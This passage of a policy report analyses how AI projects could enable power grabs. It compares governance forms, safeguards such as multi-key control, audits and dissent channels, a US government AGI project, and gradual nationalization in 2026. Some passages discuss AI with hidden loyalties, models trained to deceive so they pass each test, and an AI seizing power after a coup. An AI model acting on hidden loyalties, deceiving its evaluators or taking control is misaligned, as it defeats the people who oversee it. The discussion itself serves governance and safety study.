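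The size of the workforce therefore overstates the check, which depends on how many people understand enough to recognise a misuse. If only 1% of the 130,000 did, and each of those 1,300 had a 1% chance of reporting it, at least one report would still have been almost certain. A largely automated lab might keep 100 human staff, all of them well informed. At the same 1% each, the chance of at least one report is 63%. With only ten staff, it is below 10%.

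The staff numbers are invented, but a lab that small could do an enormous amount of work. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of AI workers, each as capable as a person and able to work around the clock. The range is wide because nobody knows how much computing power each worker would need. In 2026 the leading companies still depend on thousands of human employees, and more than 1,300 employees signed July's open letter on pacing AI development. An automated industry might not employ that many people who understood the problem.

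The AI workers might provide a check themselves. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, Davidson suggested giving work to AI that follows the law and company rules and reports suspicious activity to several powerful people, instead of AI that obeys a chief executive or president. But a million copies of one model share the same training and blind spots, so they are much closer to one independent check than to a million. The assessor should count the people who can change that training. If the head of the project can change it alone, the AI workers do not increase the number of people who must cooperate.

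It is also unclear what rules to give the AIs. Two courts may disagree about what the law requires, or a leader may give an AI false information about a crisis. Forethought warns that the people who write an AI's rules would have too much power if they also decided what the rules mean, and it sees a similar danger in letting a committee decide.

### Other people's AI, and the risk to the plotter

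In the AXRP interview, Filan raised the objection that if AI helps someone to seize power, others could use AI to stop them. Davidson answered that the two sides would not be equal. If those seizing power have exclusive access to the best AI, the defenders have worse AI. If the AI is openly loyal to a leader, that leader decides how the AI in the army and the ministries behaves, and opponents can't install their own in equipment that the government controls. The objection is therefore strongest where several organisations have comparable AI and none takes orders from another, and much weaker when there is only one project.

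A leader who relies on AI to seize power also makes an AI takeover more likely. Most people would oppose the plan, so the leader can't recruit many of them to watch the AI. The leader must still trust it with weapons and government systems. Forethought accepts that if the AI's real aims differ from the leader's, the coup might succeed and the AI might then take power for itself.

Fear of misalignment might deter a sensible plotter. Filan argued that a company able to build AI with hidden loyalties should worry that the AI already has hidden aims of its own. He added that the head of an AI company has a comfortable life and would have to be very confident to accept even a one-in-20 chance of hastening a disaster. Davidson replied that the ability to deceive doesn't show that an AI wants to, and that a company might have good evidence that its AI was sound. He also expects people to be able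 to train AI to deceive before AI learns to do so unprompted, because a large research effort could teach a model how to pass each test. He granted that a plotter would want to spread the AI faster and more widely than an honest company would, so a company that feared misalignment would hesitate.

The risk of misalignment deters only leaders who take it seriously, and those who don't are more likely to plot. Assessors also can't treat misalignment and power concentration as entirely separate risks. If a small group is enough to misuse a project, that adds to both, because some of the attempts it could make would end with an AI in control. Some remedies help with both. For example, an outside audit that looks for loyalties planted in a model may also find aims that nobody intended.

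### Group sizes for the four forms

The table below shows who could use the best AI to take power that the law doesn't give them, in an ordinary version of each form without special safeguards. It includes the baseline for comparison. The ranges are rough judgements based on who owns and commands each form. "A few dozen staff" means the teams that manage the weights, computers, deployments and monitoring. "1 to 3" means the person in charge, possibly with the people who control security and permissions.

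| Form | Smallest sufficient group while people do the work | The same group once AI does the work | Who could then block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, several companies | A chief executive and a few dozen staff | 1 to 3, in any one company | Rivals with comparable AI, and the government |
| US government project | The President, the project's head and a few dozen staff | 1 to 3 | Congress and the courts, if they learn of it in time |
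| Consortium, run by one host state | The host state's leader, the project's head and a few dozen staff | 1 to 3, or the leaders of enough states if they share the keys | Partner states that hold keys |
| Single private company | The chief executive and a few dozen staff | 1 to 3 | An independent board, and the government if its own AI is good enough |
| Licensing cap with three companies | A chief executive and a few dozen staff | 1 to 3 in one company, 3 to 9 if all three companies join in | The other two companies, and the government |

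The number of people inside an organisation who must cooperate to misuse a project hardly changes from row to row. Automation would reduce it to a few people in an ordinary private company as well as in a government project. The forms differ mainly in who outside the organisation has the means to resist, and the baseline has the most such outsiders.

A government project is particularly vulnerable to misuse by a president, because the police and army, which could act against a company's chief executive, are under the president's command. Judges, legislators or officers who refuse orders would have to block the misuse instead. A private company avoids this problem only while the state remains stronger than the company, which may stop being true if the company's lead in AI becomes decisive.

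The number of people who must cooperate to misuse a consortium's project depends almost entirely on its voting and key-sharing rules, because a partner that the others can always outvote cannot block misuse. Under a licensing cap, that number falls back to one if a president can command all the licence holders at once. Otherwise, even two or three independent companies preserve much of the protection that a merger would remove.

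### Safeguards that raise the count

The most direct safeguard is to divide control among several people. Forethought recommends requiring several people's permission to use a model without its safety restrictions. It also recommends security that holds even against the most senior executives. Different human teams should control different stages of development, even once AI could do all the work. For military AI, either several officers should each command a small part of the force, or large operations should require several people's approval.

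Requiring more keys increases the number of people who must cooperate only if the keyholders are independent. If the same president can dismiss all five keyholders, they are closer to one person than to five. A proposal should therefore state who appoints each keyholder and who can remove them. Stopping the AI should require fewer keys than using it. If a project requires three of five keys both to run a dangerous model and to shut it down, three colluding keyholders can keep it running against the wishes of the other two. It is safer to let any one keyholder halt the system for a limited time.

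Shared access gives more people the means to notice a misuse and resist it. How widely to share depends on what the AI can do:

- General planning and strategy tools should ideally be public. Otherwise a project's employees, its auditors, legislators from every major party and some foreign governments should have the same access as its leaders.
- Hacking tools should go first to the people who secure important systems, with several parties watching how they use them.
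- Weapons development should stay restricted, but under the supervision of more than one branch of government.

Each additional user with access is another possible source of leaks or misuse. But Forethought considers access for a single actor the worst case for coups, and wants dangerous capabilities to go to several trusted actors rather than to the public.

Independent auditors raise the number of people who must cooperate to misuse a project if they can see enough to find a problem and can tell someone who will act. Forethought wants them to have access to the training data, the training code and the model's internals, as well as the finished product. An auditor whom the project's head can dismiss, or who reports only to that head, does not raise this number. A national project would also need a board and auditors whom the President does not control, which raises legal problems.

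Governments can buy AI from several suppliers so that a hidden loyalty in one supplier's AI can't spread through a whole army. But if all the suppliers use AI from the same project to design their products, that project might subvert them all, so they effectively count as one supplier. Letting several companies sell a central project's models doesn't fully solve this problem, because the models still come from the same project.

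The last safeguard is protected dissent, meaning secure channels for reporting misuse and protection for the people who use them. As the example with six gatekeepers shows, protection that persuades more of the people who refuse to take part to speak up can matter as much as adding gatekeepers. Protected dissent fails if nobody outside the project has the power to respond. Forethought also proposes that AI systems alert independent outsiders when someone asks them to help with a coup.

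A powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards before seizing power. Forethought replies that some are beyond one person's reach, since a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, and that it is harder to find an excuse to remove safeguards that barely reduce productivity. Forethought also suspects that many people who would take power if given the chance would never try to create that chance. It argues for agreeing on the rules early, while nobody knows who will be in charge and even powerful people have reason to fear it will be someone else.

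## Assessing a US government project

Advocates of a US government project argue mainly from national security. Leopold Aschenbrenner gives the fullest version of this argument in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. This is mainly a forecast, although he also thinks such a project is the only sane option. In his scenario, the leading labs would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), perhaps in a joint venture with the government and the cloud companies, and they might work with the Defense Department much as Boeing does. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power.

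Aschenbrenner expects AI far beyond human ability to be the most powerful weapon in the world, so he wants the government to command it as it commands nuclear weapons. He argues that laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the US government for centuries, while the AI labs' special governance structures collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He doubts that any company could keep its model weights from Chinese spies, and he thinks regulators would be too slow once AI speeds up its own development and the situation changes every week. He isn't confident that a government project would cope either, but he prefers it to leaving the job to start-ups.

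The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a government AGI project the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 members approved. It asked Congress to fund leading AI, cloud and data centre companies through multiyear contracts. It also wanted the defense secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that decides whose orders manufacturers must fill first. The commissioners described the goal as "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The recommendation did not specify who would command the programme, how it would test its models or who could stop it. The next day the physicist Max Tegmark, in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), called the proposal a "suicide race".

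### What Washington has built so far

A year later, President Trump used the same comparison in the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calling for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The work he ordered is much narrower. The order directs the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers and federal scientific data in one platform, train models for particular scientific fields, and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments.

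In August 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) said it would produce scientific models with open weights, starting with Genesis-Science-1, which it is developing with the company Arcee. Anyone will be able to download these models, so they can't give the United States an exclusive lead. None of the models announced so far is a frontier model, and the mission relies on the companies that already make frontier models to supply them. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. According to FedScoop, they signed memorandums of understanding, and OpenAI wanted more researchers to use its models.

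The U.S. Department of Energy announced that the mission's partners had committed more than $800 million by July 2026. A project that took the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project did at its peak would cost about $122 billion a year, roughly 150 times what the partners had committed.

The Genesis Mission shows how the government can control computers it doesn't own. Oak Ridge National Laboratory leases a supercomputer called Lux and supplies the data, space, power and cooling. An Oak Ridge official told GovCIO Media that the laboratory also operates the machine (*Genesis Mission Spurs New Government Industry Partnership Model*). The executive order requires the energy secretary to report to the President every year, through his science adviser and budget office, but doesn't require a report to Congress. A frontier project built on the same platform would need stronger oversight.

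### Choices that decide who is in control

A US government project could merge the labs or contract with them. A merger pools the companies' chips and puts all their researchers under one set of rules. Contracts with several labs would lose some of these benefits, but would keep a second team able to check the first team's models. Aschenbrenner notes that private companies make parts of nuclear weapons but may never possess an assembled one. By that standard, he says, his own version of the project is unprecedentedly privatized. Any contract therefore needs to specify who may hold a complete copy of the weights.

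Either the Defense Department or the Energy Department could run the project. The Defense Department has the contracting system, but people who want the AI as a weapon would set the project's schedule. The Energy Department already runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and the Genesis Mission. The choice affects the managers' priorities more than control at the top, because the President can dismiss either secretary.

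**Who may order a pause.** A president who can both stop and restart the work alone can overrule any safety concern by restarting.

Aschenbrenner suggests the Senate should confirm the project's key officials. Congress could also require regular reports and make funding depend on them. Courts are a weaker check on a secret programme because they rule only on cases that someone can bring. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to secret surveillance because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government had intercepted their messages or was certain to.

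### Seven safety features and who could override them

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features for a government project, based partly on interviews with experts. No AGI project has tried them, though several of the features have precedents in other fields. The last column of the table below is a judgement about a project that answers to the President.

| Feature | What it would catch | Who could override it |
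|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules and a dissent channel | Dangerous abilities that technical staff notice first | Managers who decide what counts as reportable, and leaders who ignore reports |
| Pause protocols | A model that misbehaves in training or crosses a risk threshold | The Board, which decides when work resumes |
| A Board with legal authority | New training runs or internal uses without a convincing safety case | A president who can choose and dismiss its members |
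| Audit and risk monitoring | Skipped procedures, and safety methods that only appear to work | A president who can dismiss the auditor, and a Board that disregards the risk estimate |
| A geopolitics division | False alarms about China, and crises that nobody planned for | The President and his security advisers |
| A verification project | Other countries breaking an agreement to limit AI | Whoever sets its budget, and any country that refuses inspection |
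| A plan for automated research | AI doing research faster than people can check it | The Board, or a project head who controls the measurements |

Technical staff would report every quarter or so, whenever a model's effective training compute grew by a set factor, and whenever a model showed one of a list of capabilities. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a government cable system from 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time urgent intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Disputes would go to a panel of experts from outside the dissenter's chain of command, as they do at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A representative could argue the case to keep the dissenter anonymous.

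Any technician who feared an extreme and imminent danger could have a training run halted through one contact on duty, who would stay away from the model so that it couldn't manipulate them. Halts longer than about an hour would need approval from more senior people, and the Board would decide whether work resumed. The data centre would have no outside connection for a remote switch, so the President would have to go through the same contact to order a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a saboteur could abuse the technicians' power, but thinks the need for senior approval would limit the damage.

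The Board is the feature most likely to restrain a project head, because it could refuse to let the project take its next step. Technical teams would have to make a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, before training a model, after its first stage of training, before using it internally and before giving it wider permissions. The Board would need a supermajority to approve.

One of her models for appointing the Board is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, no more than three from one party. If an AGI board copied that rule and needed four votes to approve a step, the President's party couldn't approve one alone. The law would have to require four votes even when seats were empty, because if it didn't, a president could leave two seats vacant and rely on three members of his own party.

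The President's power to dismiss Board members is the larger weakness. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 and a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that June. The Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to protect such officials from dismissal since 2020.

Hastings-Woodhouse also wants to separate the people who estimate risk from those who manage it, and the people who track China from those who build AGI, so that teams don't skew their estimates to suit their own work. She proposes a hard limit on how much automated AI research may speed up the project. If development ran 30 times faster, people might need at least 30 times as many hours to review it.

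Most of these features address accidents. She leaves power concentration outside the scope of her report and would limit the Board to technical safety as far as possible. The Board could forbid a training run, but it couldn't stop a president from using a technically safe model against opponents. Only the contingency plan for a coup inside the project directly addresses power concentration, and one of its remedies, military intervention, would be little use if the commander-in-chief were the one seizing power.

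She also concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. Following her rules would therefore delay AGI, possibly for a long time. Congress could hardly adopt them and also require the project to race to AGI, as the commission wants.

### How much time pooling would gain

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, published by Epoch AI in July 2025, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated that a national project could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10^29 computing operations by the end of 2027, around 500 times the largest run when they wrote. They based this figure on two calculations. For the first, they assumed that the government would spend the same share of GDP as the Apollo programme did at its peak, about $244 billion a year, for three years. A 100-day training run on the resulting hardware would use about 1.2 × 10^29 operations.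 The second calculation, based on projected sales of Nvidia chips, gave about 3 × 10^29. Combining the two, they estimated that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average, but they expected power plants already planned for 2027 to be able to supply it.

The date no longer holds, because the calculation assumed heavy spending would begin in 2025 and no such project exists. The estimate for pooling alone is more useful. Pooling American companies' hardware would multiply the largest project's computing power by four or five. The largest training runs were growing about fourfold a year, so pooling would advance them by about a year. The gain would come only once, and the pool would include chips that companies use to serve customers.

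A year's growth in computing power brings less than a year of AI progress, because progress also depends on better methods. Berg and Ho add that developers need time for a series of experiments before a very large training run. If computing power accounts for half of progress, which is only an assumption, pooling would bring the project forward by about six months. Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, so the American lead could roughly double if China didn't react and the merger took no time.

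But the merger would take time. Aschenbrenner describes how slowly officials moved after Einstein's letter warned President Roosevelt about atomic weapons in 1939. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 to support his research, and a British report that a bomb was feasible sat unused for months in 1941. Leo Szilard, who drafted Einstein's letter, thought the authorities' slowness delayed the work by at least a year. An AGI project would also have to vet its staff, many of whom aren't US citizens. In 1940 Army intelligence advised against employing either Fermi or Szilard on secret work, and both turned out to be essential. A six-month delay would cancel the gain from pooling, and a longer one would leave the project behind where the leading company would have been without the merger.

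Having one set of safeguards may matter more than the extra time. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a single project could set its pause thresholds without fearing that a less careful American competitor would overtake it. Barnett and Scher are less hopeful. They rate the risk of misuse by malicious actors as high under light regulation of private companies and low under a US national project. But they rate the risk of losing control of AI as high under both, and think a national project would make war and lasting authoritarian rule more likely. These are judgements by researchers who think alignment is very hard, and someone more optimistic about technical safety might expect careful management to help more.

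A mandate to win would also undermine the safeguards. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, merging five fully informed teams into two lowers the risk of disaster if enmity, meaning how bad each team considers a rival's victory, stays the same. But if a national project considered a Chinese victory as bad as a disaster, enmity would double from 0.5 to 1, and the two teams would run the same 67% risk as the original five. The model is crude, but it shows how the politics needed to justify a project could cancel the benefit of fewer competitors.

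### Secrecy and dissent in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project is the closest precedent for a single secret project, although it is one wartime case. It kept its secrets from Germany and Japan but not from the Soviet Union. At least three people at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, passed information to Soviet intelligence: Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team; Theodore Hall, a teenage American physicist; and David Greenglass, an Army machinist. Fuchs and Hall worked independently, so Soviet scientists could compare their accounts. The bomb the Soviet Union tested in August 1949 closely copied the American plutonium design, and Fuchs didn't confess until the following January.

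The three men worked at a remote site under military guard, with censors reading the mail. Placing AI researchers under similar controls, as Aschenbrenner proposes, would stop many thieves but probably not every trusted insider. The loss could also be more complete. Fuchs provided a design, but the Soviet Union still had to make plutonium, whereas someone who copied model weights would need only chips to run them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. If so, merging the labs would bring the spies into the project unless vetting found them first.

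The Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress more successfully than from the Soviet Union, whose intelligence services had been receiving reports about Allied work on the bomb since 1941. Aschenbrenner writes that Congress and even the Vice President didn't know about the project, which is nearly true. Henry Wallace, Vice President until January 1945, sat on the small group that advised Roosevelt on the bomb, but his successor, Truman, knew nothing. In 1943 Truman was a senator leading an investigation into war spending, and his staff began asking about a huge plant in Washington state. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, asked him to drop the inquiry, and he did. Stimson and his colleagues briefed three leaders of the House in February 1944 and four senators that June, when the main plants were already under construction. A few more members learned of it in 1945.

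The scientists had a chance to influence the project when its original purpose disappeared. Many had joined because they feared a German bomb. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg that showed Germany was far from building one, and in May 1945 Germany surrendered. Work on the bomb continued at full speed, with Japan as the target.

In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, warned of an arms race and recommended demonstrating the bomb on an uninhabited site before any use against Japan. Officials referred the question to the four physicists who advised the Interim Committee, which was considering how to use the bomb. The four reported that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. Hastings-Woodhouse stresses that they were not full members of the committee and that their advice wasn't binding.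 One of the four, Arthur Compton, also ran the organisation the dissenters belonged to, so the review lacked the independence that her dissent panel is meant to provide.

In July 1945, 70 Chicago scientists signed a petition from Szilard asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had rejected publicly announced surrender terms. It went through Army channels and reached Stimson's office on 1 August. Truman almost certainly didn't see it before the bombing of Hiroshima five days later. Many scientists supported using the bomb, so better channels might not have changed the decision. But the dissenters couldn't take their case to Congress or the public without breaking the law. An AGI project that copied the Manhattan Project's secrecy would put its staff in the same position.

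Hastings-Woodhouse also notes that several of the scientists later concluded that mistaken beliefs about German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious. An AGI project would depend on secret estimates of Chinese progress, which outsiders would find hard to challenge.

### What a president would gain

Under the baseline, a president already has much of the authority needed to misuse AI, since he commands the armed forces and federal agencies. He can also buy AI and press companies to cooperate. But several companies hold the weights and the computers, and any of them can refuse him, challenge him in court or tell the press. A government project would put the weights, the computers and the authority under one chain of command, and the people at the top could prosecute staff who revealed classified work.

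That is a large increase in presidential control, and it would begin as soon as the companies lost their power to refuse. How much the project's design could limit that increase depends on who can still refuse. Separate contractors that held their own model weights and had a legal right to decline some uses would preserve part of today's protection. A Board that answered to Congress would help less than it might seem, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that Congress can't give executive work to an official it can remove. Anyone with a veto over the project would therefore probably have to serve in the executive branch.

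The safety gain is less certain. It could amount to several months of extra lead and more consistent rules, or to nothing if the merger were slow or the project's leaders cared mostly about beating China. Anyone who still thinks the trade-off is worthwhile should want the Board, the inspector general and the reports to Congress written into law before the merger, because a president who already controlled the project could veto a later bill, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both houses.

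## Recognizing when private labs have become government projects in practice

The US government could also gain control over AI development without merging any companies. In 2024, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis used the term "soft nationalization" for growing government control over private AI companies through many separate measures, without taking ownership. By December 2026, the US government had used several of the measures they listed, so an assessor has to check how private the companies used as a baseline still are.

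### Why control might grow in steps

Cheng and Katzke expect officials to want more control as AI matters more to national security, but doubt officials will seize the labs. A takeover would remove the competition that many policymakers credit for the American lead. It would also be difficult, because Google, Microsoft and Meta are among the world's largest companies and have built AI into the rest of their businesses. Contracts, permits and minority stakes could give the government most of what it wants with much less resistance. So they predict a series of measures, each prompted by a new concern, with full ownership as a last resort.

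They list 13 groups of measures, ranging from mild to severe. Oversight, for example, could mean requiring regular reports or permanently stationing officials inside a lab, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with inspectors at power plants. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, foreign governments hire away leading researchers, and the US government restricts researchers' travel. In another, China builds swarms of autonomous drones, and the US government puts officials on the labs' boards and requires permits for advanced chips. A complete buyout happens only in the scenario where a start-up's AI can design viruses that target particular ethnic groups.

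They also distinguish owning a lab from controlling it. The government could control hacking tools, weapons work and China's access to models while owning nothing and leaving most commercial products alone. Ownership would add little to that control and would bring legal and political trouble.

Critics objected that the label covers too much. Governments regulate most industries heavily without anyone calling it nationalization, and Cheng and Katzke agreed that the term fits their milder measures poorly. Another critic thought Cheng and Katzke treated AI as an ordinary industry, arguing that officials would find ways around the legal and economic obstacles if they came to believe that AI far beyond human ability was close. Cheng and Katzke replied that officials would probably take two to five years to become that worried and would try smaller measures in the meantime. Events in 2026 fit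 this gradual prediction, but they don't settle the disagreement, because officials haven't yet acted as if they believe such AI is close.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* divides the path to nationalization into stages. The government first demands information, then requires its permission for some model releases, and then draws the labs into classified work and decides who gets priority for chips and power. Takeover becomes a serious option only if these measures fail or a crisis strikes. Four developments could speed this up: a model with plainly dangerous abilities, a major training run that officials learn of too late, military dependence on the models, and a Chinese breakthrough.

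### What the measures take out of a company's hands

| What the government controls | Mild version | Severe version | Used on AI labs by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use a model | The lab checks its customers | Officials approve the customers | Severe version, briefly, in June 2026 |
| When the lab releases it | Voluntary testing | No release without a licence | Voluntary testing, and a request to limit one release |
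| What customers use it for | Reports of misuse | Officials override the lab's limits | The Pentagon demanded this and excluded the lab that refused |
| Who runs the company | An official adviser | The government picks directors or executives | No public evidence |
| Where the computing power goes | Reports on large clusters | Officials allocate the chips | Reports, under a 2023 order since revoked |

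The fourth row is easily misread as covering Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. He had already retired from government, and no public evidence shows that officials placed him on the board.

### The legal tools and their limits

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the President powers over defence orders and scarce materials, and also lets the President demand information. In 2023, President Biden issued an order under that information power requiring developers to report safety-test results and large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

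It is less clear that the Act could force a lab to drop its usage limits. Under Commerce Department rules, a supplier may reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, or if it doesn't supply the item. A lab could argue that its usage limits are regular terms, and that a model retrained without them is a product it doesn't supply. The argument is untested, and officials could rewrite the rules.

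Export controls work faster. They apply to sending controlled technology abroad and to showing it to a foreign national inside the United States, which the law also counts as an export. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, and Congress has exempted most of these decisions from the court review that government agencies ordinarily face.

The government can also decide what it buys and what its contractors use. Defence contracts are small for a leading lab. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic, for example, was worth up to $200 million. Supply-chain laws reach further because they let officials keep a company's products out of work that other companies do for the Pentagon.

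The Constitution restricts outright seizure more than it restricts any of these measures. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Congress could provide that authority, but the Fifth Amendment would still require just compensation, normally market value. The Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property, so a government that copied a lab's model weights against its will would probably owe compensation too. But the Court also held in that case that a company has no such claim if it knowingly hands over secrets in return for a government benefit, so a lab that shares its weights voluntarily may lose this protection.

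### From the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic to the task forces

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February its CEO, Dario Amodei, said the Pentagon had threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to drop its limits. He pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was necessary. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work as Anthropic's talks collapsed.

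On 3 March Pete Hegseth, the head of the Department of War, barred Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain under two laws, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a California judge struck down the order issued under Section 3252, a defence procurement law, and called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026).

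On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the order excluding Anthropic from the Pentagon's supply chain under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this act covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system, whereas Section 3252 concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The majority therefore didn't need to find that Anthropic was hostile. It also excused the Pentagon for skipping the procedure the law requires before an exclusion.

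The evidence was that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that the model might refuse during a live operation. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude once it was in use, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

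Anthropic can keep its limits, but it loses defence business, and contractors must remove its products from Pentagon work when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that officials might now use the act against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with military needs. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, warning of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors in a petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

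Meanwhile, the government had begun to intervene in releases. In June Trump signed an executive order that rejects compulsory licensing but invites developers to give the government 30 days' access to new models before release. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the company's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Anthropic switched both off for its customers.

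Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, but it also sells its own models. Anthropic called the flaw simple and said that other public models had similar ones. Later in June the Commerce Department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5, and on the 30th it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

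According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, Anthropic agreed as a condition of the approval to work with the government on security for future models and to report malicious use, and the department may reimpose licensing if the company breaks these commitments. In the same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI said it didn't "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default".

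In June, Trump said the government might take equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026), and under one proposal OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund. By July, OpenAI's Sam Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company give 5% of its equity to US sovereign funds, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to own 50% of the large AI companies.

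The White House accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September gave the government few direct powers, because its promises can't be enforced in court, as NDTV Profit reported. A week later, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI), led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult AI companies, consumers and religious groups, among others.

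The Justice Department's task force, announced on 5 November, may matter more. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* says that prosecutors should notify the task force, when asked, before they open an AI investigation, bring charges or settle a case. The task force is also the department's main contact with Clayton's group. This arrangement could make enforcement more consistent, but it could also give the White House early notice of cases against labs it wanted to reward or punish. State governments act independently. In November, California sued OpenAI for allegedly developing models without necessary safeguards.

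### The Intel stake and the US Steel golden share

The size of a government's stake in a company determines how much of the profit the government receives, but its control depends on the rights attached to the stake. Two deals from 2025 show the difference.

| | Intel | US Steel |
|---|---|---|
| What the government holds | About 10% of the common stock | One "golden share" with no claim on profits |
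| What it gave | $8.9 billion, including $5.7 billion in grants already awarded but not paid | Approval for Nippon Steel to buy the company |
| Board | No seat | May appoint one independent director |
| Votes and vetoes | Agreed to vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions | Veto over moving the headquarters, shifting jobs abroad, cutting promised investment and some plant closures |

US Steel's charter gives the vetoes to Trump by name while he is President. The Wall Street Journal reported that in September 2025 the company dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after Lutnick warned that Trump would block it. A similar share in an AI lab could give a president, at no cost to taxpayers, a veto over releases, safety limits or the sale of the company.

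Governments can also influence companies without formal rights. Trump called for the resignation of Intel's chief executive days before announcing the Intel deal. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that the White House was instrumental in reinstating Jensen Huang as head of Nvidia, which makes most leading AI chips. Trump said in late November that he "would have loved" a stake in Nvidia too, but feared a lawsuit.

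The count of 41 comes from the Cato Institute, which favours free markets. Its *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* notes that 22 of the deals were still only announcements and that the administration had built the portfolio without asking Congress. The Senate's defence bill would authorise the Pentagon to buy stakes until 2037, but only in suppliers of critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries.

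*The Siren Song of the Golden Share*, from the free-market R Street Institute, opposes both full and partial government ownership of technology companies, arguing that it reliably brings stagnation and cronyism even when the stake is small. "Reliably" is too strong for state ownership in general. The US government formed the Conrail freight railway from bankrupt lines in 1976 and sold it as a profitable company in 1987, although deregulation helped, and railways change more slowly than AI. The conflict of interest is harder to dismiss, because a government that owned part of one lab would also regulate that lab's competitors and choose among the labs as a customer.

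There is also a serious case for public ownership. If AGI replaces much human work, a large part of national income could go to the labs' shareholders, and a public stake would give everyone a share. Voters can also remove a government, but they have no say over a company's board. The income argument supports a fund with non-voting shares, perhaps along the lines of Altman's 5%. The accountability argument requires voting rights, and a 50% voting stake would come close to control of the board. But if the executive branch cast those votes, the President, who already commands the army and the police, would gain more control over AI. An independent fund that answered to Congress would reduce this danger if the President couldn't dismiss its managers.

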